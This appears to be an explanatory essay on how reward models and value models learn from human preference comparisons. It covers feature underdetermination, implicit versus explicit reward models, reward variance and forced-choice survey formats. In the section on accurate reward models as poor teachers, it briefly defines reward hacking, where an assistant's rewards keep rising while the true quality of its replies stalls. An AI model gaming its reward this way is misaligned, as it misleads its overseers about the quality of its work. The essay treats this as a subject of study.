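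Reward models learn from comparisons between whole replies, which are very different from the single word "LOVE". Models that fit the same data are most likely to differ where data is scarce, so someone could accept all of these findings and still expect the models to agree about ordinary replies.

The 2026 paper responds that its results hold across 54 questions and that longer answers show similar patterns. The first point doesn't help much, because all 54 questions ask for a single word. For the second, the paper relies on the 2025 study, which used an algorithm that searches for very high-scoring sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens. But the searches for two- and three-token answers used only the Gemma version of the "freedom" and "love" pair, so they can't show that the families differ. The longer answers the algorithm found were also strange. One of the highest-scoring, which contained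 the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", is no closer to ordinary training data than "LOVE" is.

Another part of the 2025 study is more useful here. Christian and colleagues had the ten reward models score 7,530 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. On average, the rankings from two reward models had a Kendall correlation of 0.55, meaning they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Agreement with the website's visitors was lower, averaging 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Some disagreement with the visitors is to be expected, because they aren't a representative sample and they also saw pictures. But the models all saw the same text and still disagreed on more than a fifth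 of the pairs. These answers are also short, averaging about two words, but they are at least things that someone might say.

The scores also may not measure a reward model's values, which is a question of construct validity. Psychologists checked the word lists against other evidence about people, but a high score for "freedom" doesn't establish that a reward model would give higher scores to advice that respects someone's freedom. Part of the score is unrelated to values. In 2025, the researchers found that eight of the ten models tended to give more common words higher scores on the "greatest thing" question, and seven did so on the "worst thing" question.

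Differences that appear far from the training data may still matter. Training an assistant with a reward model pushes the assistant towards high-scoring replies, which may include some unlike any that annotators compared. Companies usually limit this by penalising the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. Neither study trained assistants with these reward models to see whether one gave more individualistic advice than another. The 2026 paper infers an effect on assistants from the highest-scoring tokens. This inference is reasonable but needs to be tested on full-length replies.

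### The same data and base model, but different cues

How a reward model calculates the reward can alter what it learns, as can a change of base model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two types of reward model that can share a base model, a data set and the Bradley–Terry penalty, and differ only in how they calculate the reward.

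An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a final layer that turns the network's list of numbers for a prompt and reply, called a hidden representation, into a score. An implicit reward model has no final scoring layer. Its reward for a reply y to a prompt x depends on how much more probable training has made that reply:

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the trained language model, π₀ is the model before training and β is a fixed positive number. If training doubles the probability of a reply, its reward is β × ln 2, or about 0.69β.

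The researchers trained both types on six base models and tested them on three kinds of comparison. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New comparisons from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same replies, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
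| Maths | New comparisons from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers with different surface wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths results are the clearest example in this literature of reward models that differ despite similar accuracy. The explicit and implicit models were a tenth of a percentage point apart in accuracy on new comparisons from the same source, but on maths answers from another source, the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit models were close to chance.

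A smaller experiment helps to explain why. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both types of model to prefer agreement. Both got every comparison right on those replies. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The implicit models therefore preferred disagreement in almost every paraphrased comparison.

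The explanation starts with what happens to a new reply after one step of training. For an explicit model, if the hidden representations stay fixed, the change in the new reply's reward is proportional to:

h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where h is the hidden representation of a prompt and reply. The reward rises if the new reply's representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen reply than with that of the rejected one. These representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen reply usually benefits too.

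For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the replies have in common. A language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so if training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of a reply, it has to make other openings less likely. "Certainly" may lose the most because it was already a likely opening. The reward for a reply that means the same thing can therefore fall. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token replies and fixed representations. Under those conditions, an implicit model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens that weren't in its training data, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if its representations are well organised. Their experiments used longer replies and let the representations change, and the results still fit the theory.

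They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3% of test comparisons but couldn't produce any correct routes. So implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them.

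After training on chat, the implicit models did about ten points better than the explicit ones on maths and code, and the researchers expect that other causes besides wording play a part. After training on maths, both types were 97% accurate on maths but close to guessing on chat and code. So the difference is not simply that explicit models have the right features and implicit models have the wrong ones.

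### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy is weak evidence of what a reward model rewards. A more practical test is to train an assistant with the model and measure how good the assistant becomes, though this doesn't isolate the features the model rewards either. In earlier work on what makes a reward model a good teacher, Razin and colleagues prove that a more accurate reward model can produce slower improvement than a less accurate one.

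The reason is that training depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to give any of three replies to a question, and two reward models score them like this:

| Reply | True value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Best | 1 | 0.51 | 0.8 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one pair wrong, scoring the middling reply above the best one. But A's scores are so close together that training with them changes the assistant very slowly. In the simplest version of this training, where the probability of each reply can change separately, the average true value of the assistant's replies initially rises 40 times as fast with B as with A.

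B's advantage doesn't last. If training continued until the assistant always gave the reply that B scores highest, the average true value would return to its starting value of 0.5. With A, it would reach 1. Researchers call it reward hacking when an assistant's rewards keep rising while the true quality of its replies stalls or falls.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. This scaling wouldn't help if A also had very large gaps between replies that this assistant almost never gives, because those gaps would already take up most of the available range. Razin and colleagues measure the relevant spread by *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the replies the assistant is likely to give. They prove that, other things being equal, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the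 variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the theorem's minimum time rises tenfold.

They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human judges to define the true value of each reply. They trained five reward models, which ranked 59–66% of pairs of the assistant's own replies correctly. They made a sixth, which was 100% accurate, by shrinking the gaps between the true values without changing their order. Over six passes through the training prompts, true value improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. Early on, training with some of the imperfect models even worked better than training on the true values directly. Across these reward models, early improvement in true value had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the assistant's own replies. A measure that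 combined variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but all of these correlations come from only a handful of models.

The perfectly accurate model still had the right features. It was a compressed copy of the true values, so it responded to exactly the same properties of a reply and ranked every pair in the same order. In the earlier poem example, a builder could calculate the correct total from kindness and candour, then shrink the gaps between the totals. The features would be as good as before, but the model would be a worse teacher. Likewise, B's early success could come from large gaps between its scores, even if it partly rewards the wrong thing.

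How a company uses the scores also matters. Some systems generate several replies and return the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores counts there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, including the "freedom" and "love" pair, to train several different language models. The best reward model for one language model wasn't always the best for another, even though the reward models and their features stayed the same.

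## Can more preference data settle which features are right?

In the reward-model experiments by Christian and colleagues, extra comparisons mostly closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but the gap between Llama and Qwen remained. Similarly, if a builder has two rival feature sets, more data might settle which set is right, or it might only make both models more precise, depending on why the existing data don't settle it.

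### Three reasons why data may not decide

In the earlier example, completeness and confident tone favoured different replies in one pair in 20, so a builder needed about 400 pairs to get the 20 disagreements that would separate them. If the features disagreed in only one pair in 1,000, more of the same data would still separate them, but the builder would need about 20,000 pairs, which is within reach of an AI company.

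Now suppose the two features always vary together in the data, because a single language model wrote all the replies and always sounds sure when it gives a full answer. The features are then confounded, meaning that either could explain the choices. Collecting more replies from that language model won't help. The builder needs pairs that separate the features, such as those with a confident reply that leaves out half the answer. About 20 such pairs would be enough.

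No choices between options can decide between equivalent feature sets, such as kindness and candour against their sum and difference.

| How often the features disagree | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Completeness and tone favour different replies in one pair in 1,000 | More of the same data |
| Never in this data | Every complete reply sounds confident | Different options, such as complete but hesitant replies |
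| Never in any data | Kindness and candour, or their sum and difference | Evidence other than choices between options |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* makes a similar distinction between transient underdetermination, where the evidence at hand doesn't settle which theory is right, and permanent underdetermination, where no possible evidence would. In a well-known permanent case, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. One natural response is to drop the claim about the universe's speed and keep the rest of the theory.

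A builder can similarly report only total scores and make no claim about how they divide into features. Eldagla and colleagues did roughly this when they interpreted only the combined direction in their model. Total scores are enough for making predictions, but not for a company that wants to stop rewarding one feature.

### Nobody can test features on their own

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists can test hypotheses only in groups. One of his examples was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light travels faster in air. But the particle theory's prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the particles. Duhem thought that physicists could have changed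 those assumptions and made the particle theory match the experiment, if they had thought it worth the effort. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and held that people could keep any belief "come what may" if they changed enough of their other beliefs.

A value model's predictions also depend on the combined assumptions that people respond to these features, that the scores measure them, that people add them up with fixed weights, that the inconsistency in people's choices follows the logistic curve, and that everyone understood the question in the same way. Suppose the kindness-and-candour model predicts badly when the poem's writer is a professional. People may be responding to a third feature, such as expertise. The features may be right but the weights may not be fixed, because people value candour more when the writer can use it. Or some annotators may have taken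 "better" to mean "more useful to the writer" while others took it to mean "nicer to receive". More comparisons of the same kind would confirm that the model fails, but adding a feature, letting the weights vary or clarifying the question might each fix it.

In the Community Alignment data, for example, Movva and colleagues found that replies emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they concluded that sustainability simply wasn't relevant to the prompts. The annotators' politics also gave little reason to think they disliked environmentalism, since 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Someone who asks for a good restaurant may be annoyed by a paragraph about packaging and still care about the environment, so it is a mistake to assume that a preference against mentioning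 a topic is a preference against the topic itself.

This mistake didn't show up in the accuracy of the researchers' predictions. Their features describe the replies without the prompts, and adding the prompts didn't improve the predictions. Another 100,000 comparisons from the same source would have made the 34-point figure more precise but wouldn't have clarified what it meant.

There is no general rule for deciding which assumption to blame. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an extra planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same repair for Mercury, proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist and the fault lay in Newton's theory. In both cases, astronomers learned more by checking the proposed repair separately than by recording the orbit again. A separate check for sustainability would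 be to collect comparisons on prompts where the environment matters, such as a request for advice on heating a house.

### What a data set is able to measure

Movva and colleagues' method helps identify which options a data set lacks. They distinguish a data set's measurable preferences, which are the ways the two replies in a pair consistently differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which reply people chose.

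To find the measurable preferences, the researchers turn each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for an average pair. The researchers keep this number small because they assume that two replies differ in only a few ways a person would notice. Using more features, in total or per pair, produced redundant features and hardly improved predictions. The researchers train a separate autoencoder for each of seven data sets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

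A language model then names each feature, and the researchers keep only the features whose names still fit on 300 new pairs. No step so far uses people's choices, so a builder could check what a data set can measure before paying anyone to label it.

The last step uses the choices to fit a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature affects a reply's chance of winning while holding the difference in word count constant. Without this control, features that resemble length appear as preferences, which is another case of Duhem's point.

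Two of the data sets show how much the features depend on the replies annotators compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all, so PRISM's features include a neutral tone and refusing to give an opinion. Community Alignment asked one language model for four replies with diverse values. Those replies differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or take an optimistic view. A builder with only PRISM might conclude that people care mostly about balance and directness. A million more comparisons collected in the same way would make that conclusion look more secure, but they would still include few of the differences that Community Alignment was designed to produce.

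Combining data sets doesn't always help either. The researchers had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 examples from each of five data sets and found that some features help a reply in one data set but hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raise a reply's chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, but lower it in HH-RLHF, an older collection of comparisons for training assistants. A critical stance helps on Reddit but hurts in Community Alignment. The groups of people may have different values, or the same feature may serve a different purpose in a different setting. For example, a joke that is welcome on a forum can be out of place in a reply to someone asking for help. A builder who pooled the data could get a weight near zero for jokes and wrongly conclude that nobody cares about them.

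These features recover about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's preferences, and 84% of the improvement that the full embeddings allow. So the short list loses little of the useful information in the embeddings, but the reward model uses information in the replies that the list lacks.

The researchers also checked the features against explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This check is useful because the method doesn't use the explanations. But people explaining a choice between two replies usually mention a difference between them, and the active features are the ones that differ. Some of the gap would therefore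 appear even if the features had no effect on the choice. The result is better evidence that the features describe differences people notice than that those differences determined their choices.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's preferences, but note that a model can learn them whether or not they do. In the HH-RLHF dataset, for example, annotators tended to reject replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They may only have wanted an answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn from their choices to penalise all expressions of uncertainty, including honest ones.

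### When the question creates the value

A missing option can also make people appear to hold a value they would reject if asked. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people and their age, sex, fitness and social status.

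The researchers measured each factor's effect as a difference in probability, averaged over all the other factors. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, with a standard error of less than a tenth of a point. The effects in favour of women, fit people and people of high status were weaker. These estimates are extremely precise by the usual standards of preference data.

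However, a visitor who thought that cars should ignore a person's age or sex couldn't say so. A German ethics commission had taken this view in 2017, when it proposed banning distinctions based on personal features. In Movva and colleagues' terms, equal treatment wasn't a measurable preference, because neither outcome represented it.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned about 2,350 people in the US and the UK to one of two versions of a survey. One version asked which of two groups a self-driving car should save. The other added a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose between them chose to save women, while 97.9% of those who had the third option chose equal treatment.

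A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would score women about 2.0 points above men, since σ(2.0) is about 0.88. That gap is four times the one between the two replies in the poem example, even though almost everyone in the other group wanted cars to ignore sex. Both results can be true of the same people, because someone can think that sex shouldn't matter and still lean towards women when forced to choose. A forced choice records which way people lean but not how strongly, so if nearly everyone leans slightly in the same direction, the fitted gap will be large even though the preference is weak.

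The Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the new survey had its own bias, because its first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study, where the third option described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6%, and for ignoring social status 84.7%. But Awad and colleagues note that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, and that 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

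Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data in a third format. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 people, the most common setting for sex, fitness and two other factors was equal treatment. People still had strong preferences on age, lawfulness and the number of lives, and for humans over pets. The sliders clearly conflicted with the scenarios only on social status, where people favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equal treatment on the slider.

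The two teams largely agree about sex and status but disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider users favoured the young. The sliders may have influenced people's answers, because each started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, although over 99% of users moved at least one. The surveys also differ in who took part and in whether they asked about accidents or policies. Another 40 million forced choices wouldn't resolve the disagreement about age, because the Moral Machine's estimate is already precise and the doubt is about what it means.

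Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that people don't yet have settled preferences about such cases, and that each method brings out a different part of an inconsistent set. There is a good deal of psychological evidence for this sort of effect. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how they had to express them. One took place in a Las Vegas casino and used these two bets:

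| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. When players had to choose, about half took each bet. When they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each, about 88% asked more for the riskier bet. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts on offer, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

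A value model with "chance of winning" and "size of prize" as features would therefore need different weights for the two tasks, and more data from one task would not reveal the right weights for the other. Both tasks involve the same features, so this is a bigger problem for the weights than for the list of features. Reversals disappeared, however, in some market experiments in which players repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. People who rate chat replies or imaginary accidents rarely get that kind of practice.

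### Letting people flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler change of format. They asked 122 people to make 15 choices between two kidney patients. Of these people, 62 had the option to flip a coin, while the other 60 had to pick a patient.

In the forced group, 83% of the votes went to the more popular patient. In the coin group, 62% went to that patient, 8% to the other and 30% to the coin. If people choose the coin only when they have no preference between the patients, the coin votes should split evenly when people have to choose, and the popular patient would get 77%. If the coin votes instead split in the same proportion as the other votes, the popular patient would get 89%. The actual figure of 83% lies between the two, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses. Their test compares total votes, though each person cast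 15, so it probably overstates the certainty somewhat.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin votes would have gone to the popular patient in a forced choice. Many people therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient but preferred to leave the decision to chance. They may have thought a coin was fairer, or not wanted the responsibility. A forced choice would record which patient they leaned towards, but not that they were reluctant to choose.

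McElfresh and colleagues turn several explanations of indecision into mathematical models. In each one, every possible answer has a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to that score. Let u(A) and u(B) be the two options' totals, and let λ be the appeal of the coin. Two of the models are:

- People flip when the options are close. A's score is u(A) − u(B), B's is u(B) − u(A), and the coin's is λ.
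- People flip when neither option is good enough. A's score is u(A), B's is u(B), and the coin's is λ.

If the coin is no longer an option, and anyone who would have flipped it thinks again until they choose A or B, the probability of choosing A becomes σ(2[u(A) − u(B)]) in the first model and σ(u(A) − u(B)) in the second. Halving the totals in the first model removes the 2, and both are then the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't include the coin's appeal. Forced choices therefore can't show which explanation is right, or even whether people were reluctant to choose.

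When people can also flip a coin, the two explanations make different predictions. The first pair in the table is the two replies to the poem. The coin's appeal is set so that a third of people flip it under either explanation. Each reply in the second pair is two points better than its counterpart in the first.

| Totals for A and B | Forced to choose, pick A | Coin flips if people flip when options are close | Coin flips if people flip when neither is good enough |
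|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.0 | 62% | 33% | 33% |
| 4.5 and 4.0 | 62% | 33% | 6% |

A few dozen answers about the second pair would probably distinguish 33% from 6%, whereas a million forced choices would not. McElfresh and colleagues also allow for people who pick at random when they can't flip. In that case, the forced choices would slightly reflect the indecision. For the second pair, 58% would pick A under one explanation and 61% under the other. But a builder could interpret that difference only by assuming something about how people behave when they have to choose.

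Choices also become harder to predict when people can decline to make them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) fitted models to a larger set of kidney decisions that McElfresh and colleagues had collected. A small neural network predicted 76.6% of held-out answers when people had to choose and 66.6% when they could flip a coin instead. A decision tree's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 64.4%. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a guess is less likely to be right with three possible answers than with two. Still, a model trained only on forced choices would get every coin flip wrong, and its 77% accuracy on those choices would not reveal this.

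Dickerson and colleagues gave the same option to language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information". A builder who used such models instead of human annotators would have found little indecision, whatever the format.

### Evidence that doesn't exist yet

The coin illustrates a reply that the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made in 1991 to pessimism about underdetermination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they argued that two theories with the same observable consequences today may not have the same consequences later. Scientists invent instruments that let them observe more. A theory also needs background assumptions to predict anything, and those assumptions change as knowledge grows. Changing the answer sheet served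 as a simple new instrument, because it made it possible to distinguish the two explanations of indecision.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same consequences can have different amounts of support, because evidence for a theory can come from outside its own predictions. For example, a theory may follow from a more general one that other findings support. The same applies to feature sets that predict the same choices. If psychologists found that people notice kindness quickly, remember it and describe others in terms of it, but found nothing similar for kindness minus candour, that would be a reason to prefer kindness as a feature.

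Critics answer that even if new evidence eliminates one rival explanation, another may take its place, so an equally good alternative could exist whenever anyone has to decide what to believe. Offering a coin flip can distinguish the two explanations in the table, but people might also choose to flip because both patients deserve the kidney, or because each is better in some respect.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks that people who doubt a theory should produce a rival, not just say that one could exist. That seems reasonable. The demand is often hard to meet in physics, but it is easy to meet for value models, because anyone can replace two features with their sum and difference, or score replies for tone instead of honesty, and refit the model in an afternoon. If a builder hasn't tried this, the absence of rivals is little evidence that the model's features are right.

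Features that nobody has thought of are harder to guard against. Kyle Stanford (2001) argues in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* that theories nobody has thought of are the more serious threat in science, and that they needn't be exact equivalents of current theories to pose it. His evidence is historical. For example, the observations that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported Newton's, but nobody in Aristotle's time had thought of Newton's theory. If scientists have repeatedly been in that position, they are probably in it now. Other philosophers have criticised this inference, and Stanford accepts that history provides only fallible evidence for it.

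Value models have a much shorter history, but the kidney studies fit the pattern to some extent. Freedman and colleagues' model left out dependents. Keswani and colleagues later included them, but their interviews then turned up considerations that the longer list also missed, such as whether a patient was to blame for drinking. Builders have an advantage over physicists because they can ask people which features matter. Some people in Freedman and colleagues' first survey had mentioned dependents, even though the model left them out.

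A builder can also look for signs of a missing feature in people's choices. If a reward model with implicit features predicts those choices much better than the builder's list does, as it did for Movva and colleagues, then the list is missing something in the replies that affects the choices or correlates with them. But this check works only for features that vary in the data. Freedman and colleagues' participants compared patients without knowing whether any of them had children, so even a perfect predictor of their choices could not have shown whether the list should include dependents.

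## When does a good fit count as evidence, and when is prediction enough?

Suppose a value model built on the completeness of chat replies predicts 80% of people's choices. Whether that supports completeness as a feature depends on facts that the number doesn't include. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000), list three things that a reader needs to know about a theory that fits the data:

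- what the theory could not have fitted
- how firmly the data rule out the results it could not have fitted
- how likely other results were, since the theory might have fitted anything that anyone expected.

Roberts and Pashler wrote about psychological theories with free parameters, which are numbers researchers adjust to fit the data. A value model's weights are free parameters too. If they can take any value, a model that uses kindness and candour can represent a preference for gentle replies or for blunt ones, so neither preference would count against it. But the model must give the same total to two replies that are equally kind and equally candid, so it predicts an even split between them. If 20 people chose and split evenly, the true share who prefer the first reply could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If 2,000 people split evenly, the range would narrow to about 48% to 52%,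 and the model would have passed a much stricter test.

Testing on held-out data guards against memorisation, but it doesn't show how many other feature sets would have scored the same.

### Possible failures and plausible failures

In 2015, the psychologists Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed measuring how much a model could fit by reporting the proportion of all possible data patterns it can predict. Evans, Howard and colleagues replied in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* (2017) that this proportion is an unreliable measure of complexity, even when comparing two models where one is a special case of the other. They recommend established methods, including cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-out data.

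Another approach is to fit models to random data. *Rethinking Complexity in item response theory models* (2016) did this with 1,000 random data sets and several models of how people answer test questions. Two of the models tended to fit whatever data were used, while two others seldom fitted well. The number of parameters is a poor guide to this kind of flexibility. *Fitting Propensity of Factor Models* describes earlier simulations in which some structures fit more data than others with the same number of parameters. So a value model may be flexible even if it has few features.

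The more basic objection in Vanpaemel (2020), *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, is that measures of complexity show only that a bad fit was possible, whereas a strong test requires that a bad fit was plausible. Suppose three replies to the poem have kindness and candour scores of (2, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1). A model with positive weights looks very restrictive because it allows only one of the six possible rankings, but it gets little credit for predicting that ranking because almost anyone would have expected it.

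Vanpaemel's solution is a "data prior", a statement of how plausible different results are, written without using the new data. People may disagree about what to put in it, but a builder can make it less subjective by fitting rival models to earlier data and seeing how they perform.

### How the same accuracy can be weak or strong evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after a test that a feature set is right rather than its rival equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the test result if the feature set is right, divided by the probability of the same result if the rival is right.

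Suppose a builder has two feature sets, one based on completeness and the other on confident tone, and thinks they are equally likely to be what people respond to. If people respond to completeness, the completeness set has a 0.90 probability of reaching 80% accuracy on ordinary replies. If they respond to confident tone, it still has a 0.85 probability of reaching 80%, because complete replies usually sound confident. If the completeness set then reaches 80%, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and the probability that people respond to completeness rises from 50% to 51%.

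Now suppose the test replies come from experts who often give full answers hesitantly. If people were choosing on tone, F would have only a 0.05 probability of reaching 80% accuracy. The likelihood ratio is then 18, so the same accuracy raises the probability to 95%.

| Test | Chance of 80% if F is right | Chance of 80% if the rival is right | Belief in F after success | Belief in F after failure |
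|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 0.90 | 0.85 | 51% | 40% |
| Experts' replies | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |

Repeating the weak test doesn't help much. Even if the results were independent, it would take 52 successes in a row to raise the probability of F to 95%. They wouldn't be independent, because whatever links tone to completeness in one batch of replies probably links them in the next. A success also raises the probability of F by less when F has more rivals. If F has ten rivals, each as likely as F, and would reach 80% with probability 0.85 if any one of them were right, a success raises the probability of F from 9.1% to 9.6%.

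The rival has to be specific for this to work. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a test supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis would probably not have passed so well had it been false. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) object that how well a false hypothesis would have passed depends on what is true instead. One white swan is strong evidence that 90% of swans are white if the only alternative is that all swans are black, but very weak evidence if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white. The three authors score a planned test by the average absolute value of the log likelihood ratio. By that measure, the test on experts' replies scores about 25 times as high as the test on ordinary replies.

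Careful researchers can miss this problem for years. In a well-known 2008 experiment, people looked at coloured squares and then said whether one had changed. The results favoured the theory that people remember each square perfectly or not at all over the theory that memories vary continuously in strength. On a graph of correct detections against false alarms, the all-or-none theory predicts a straight line and the continuous theory predicts a curve, but the two nearly coincide in one region. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024) found in *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* that data from several such experiments couldn't distinguish the theories. The continuous models fitted better under conditions that could distinguish them.

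### Do gains in accuracy show that preferences have many dimensions?

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, draw a conclusion about people from gains in accuracy. They trained ten language models to predict choices in HH-RLHF, first from the text alone and then with four added features: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. All ten models improved. These are the results for the best one:

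| Information used | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

Oprea and Bâra take these gains to suggest that human preference signals are "inherently multi-dimensional" and that text embeddings alone can't approximate them well.

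The test set has 8,550 pairs, and if the researchers used them all, the margin of error on an accuracy of 83% is about 0.8 points. Luck in the choice of test pairs can't explain a gain of 11 points. But the tables give a single figure for each model, so a reader can't tell how much that figure would change if someone repeated the training.

Finding no gains would have counted against the hypothesis, and so perhaps would a gain that came entirely from one feature. But the results also fit the opposite hypothesis, that people respond to a single overall quality and each feature picks up a little of it. Each feature would then help alone, and the four together would help more. The separate gains add up to 16 points, while the joint gain is 11, so the features seem to overlap, as they would if they reflected one quality. This is only weak evidence, because gains also get harder to make as accuracy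 rises.

The added features also come from the same prompts and replies that the text-only models take as input, so the gains show that those models weren't using some of the useful information in the text. The improved model still gives each reply a single total, as any Bradley–Terry model does.

The paper includes no comparison that shows how likely such gains would be if the hypothesis were false. The four features hardly differ between chosen and rejected replies. Average lengths are 956 and 940 characters, for example, and about 72–73% of both groups contain refusals. Yet adding the refusal feature raises accuracy by two points. Oprea and Bâra attribute this to the features working in combination with one another and with the text. That is plausible, because people may welcome a refusal of a dangerous request and dislike a refusal of a harmless one, which would leave the overall rates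 about equal. Their model can represent this by multiplying each feature by the numbers that describe the text. But if 1,024 numbers describe the text, four features add over 4,000 weights, which might account for some of the improvement.

### Random features and harder comparisons

One way to find out is to replace the four features with four columns of random numbers and retrain the model. Its held-out accuracy should stay at about 72%. If it rose, something other than the features' meaning must be the cause, such as the extra weights or test pairs that had leaked into the training data.

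Shuffled features make a slightly better control. The researchers would give each reply the four scores of some other reply. This preserves the range of every feature and the correlations among them, but breaks their connection to the text. Shuffling one feature at a time would also show how much each one adds to the other three.

The real features would probably beat both controls, which would be useful to know. But this would show only that the features carry information about people's choices. The number of headings in a reply could pass the same test. Dawes's random weights were a more demanding baseline for claims about weights, because they kept the sensible features and the signs of their weights. A claim about features should likewise be tested against plausible rival features.

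For example, the researchers could collect a large pool of measurable text properties, such as sentence length, the number of commas and the share of rare words. They could then draw 200 random sets of four properties and train the same model on each set. If 170 sets reached 83%, the chance that a random set would do so would be about 0.85, and reaching that score would be weak evidence for the original four features. If only ten did, the chance would be about 0.05. Either result would give the researchers an estimate of the probability that was assumed in the Bayesian example.

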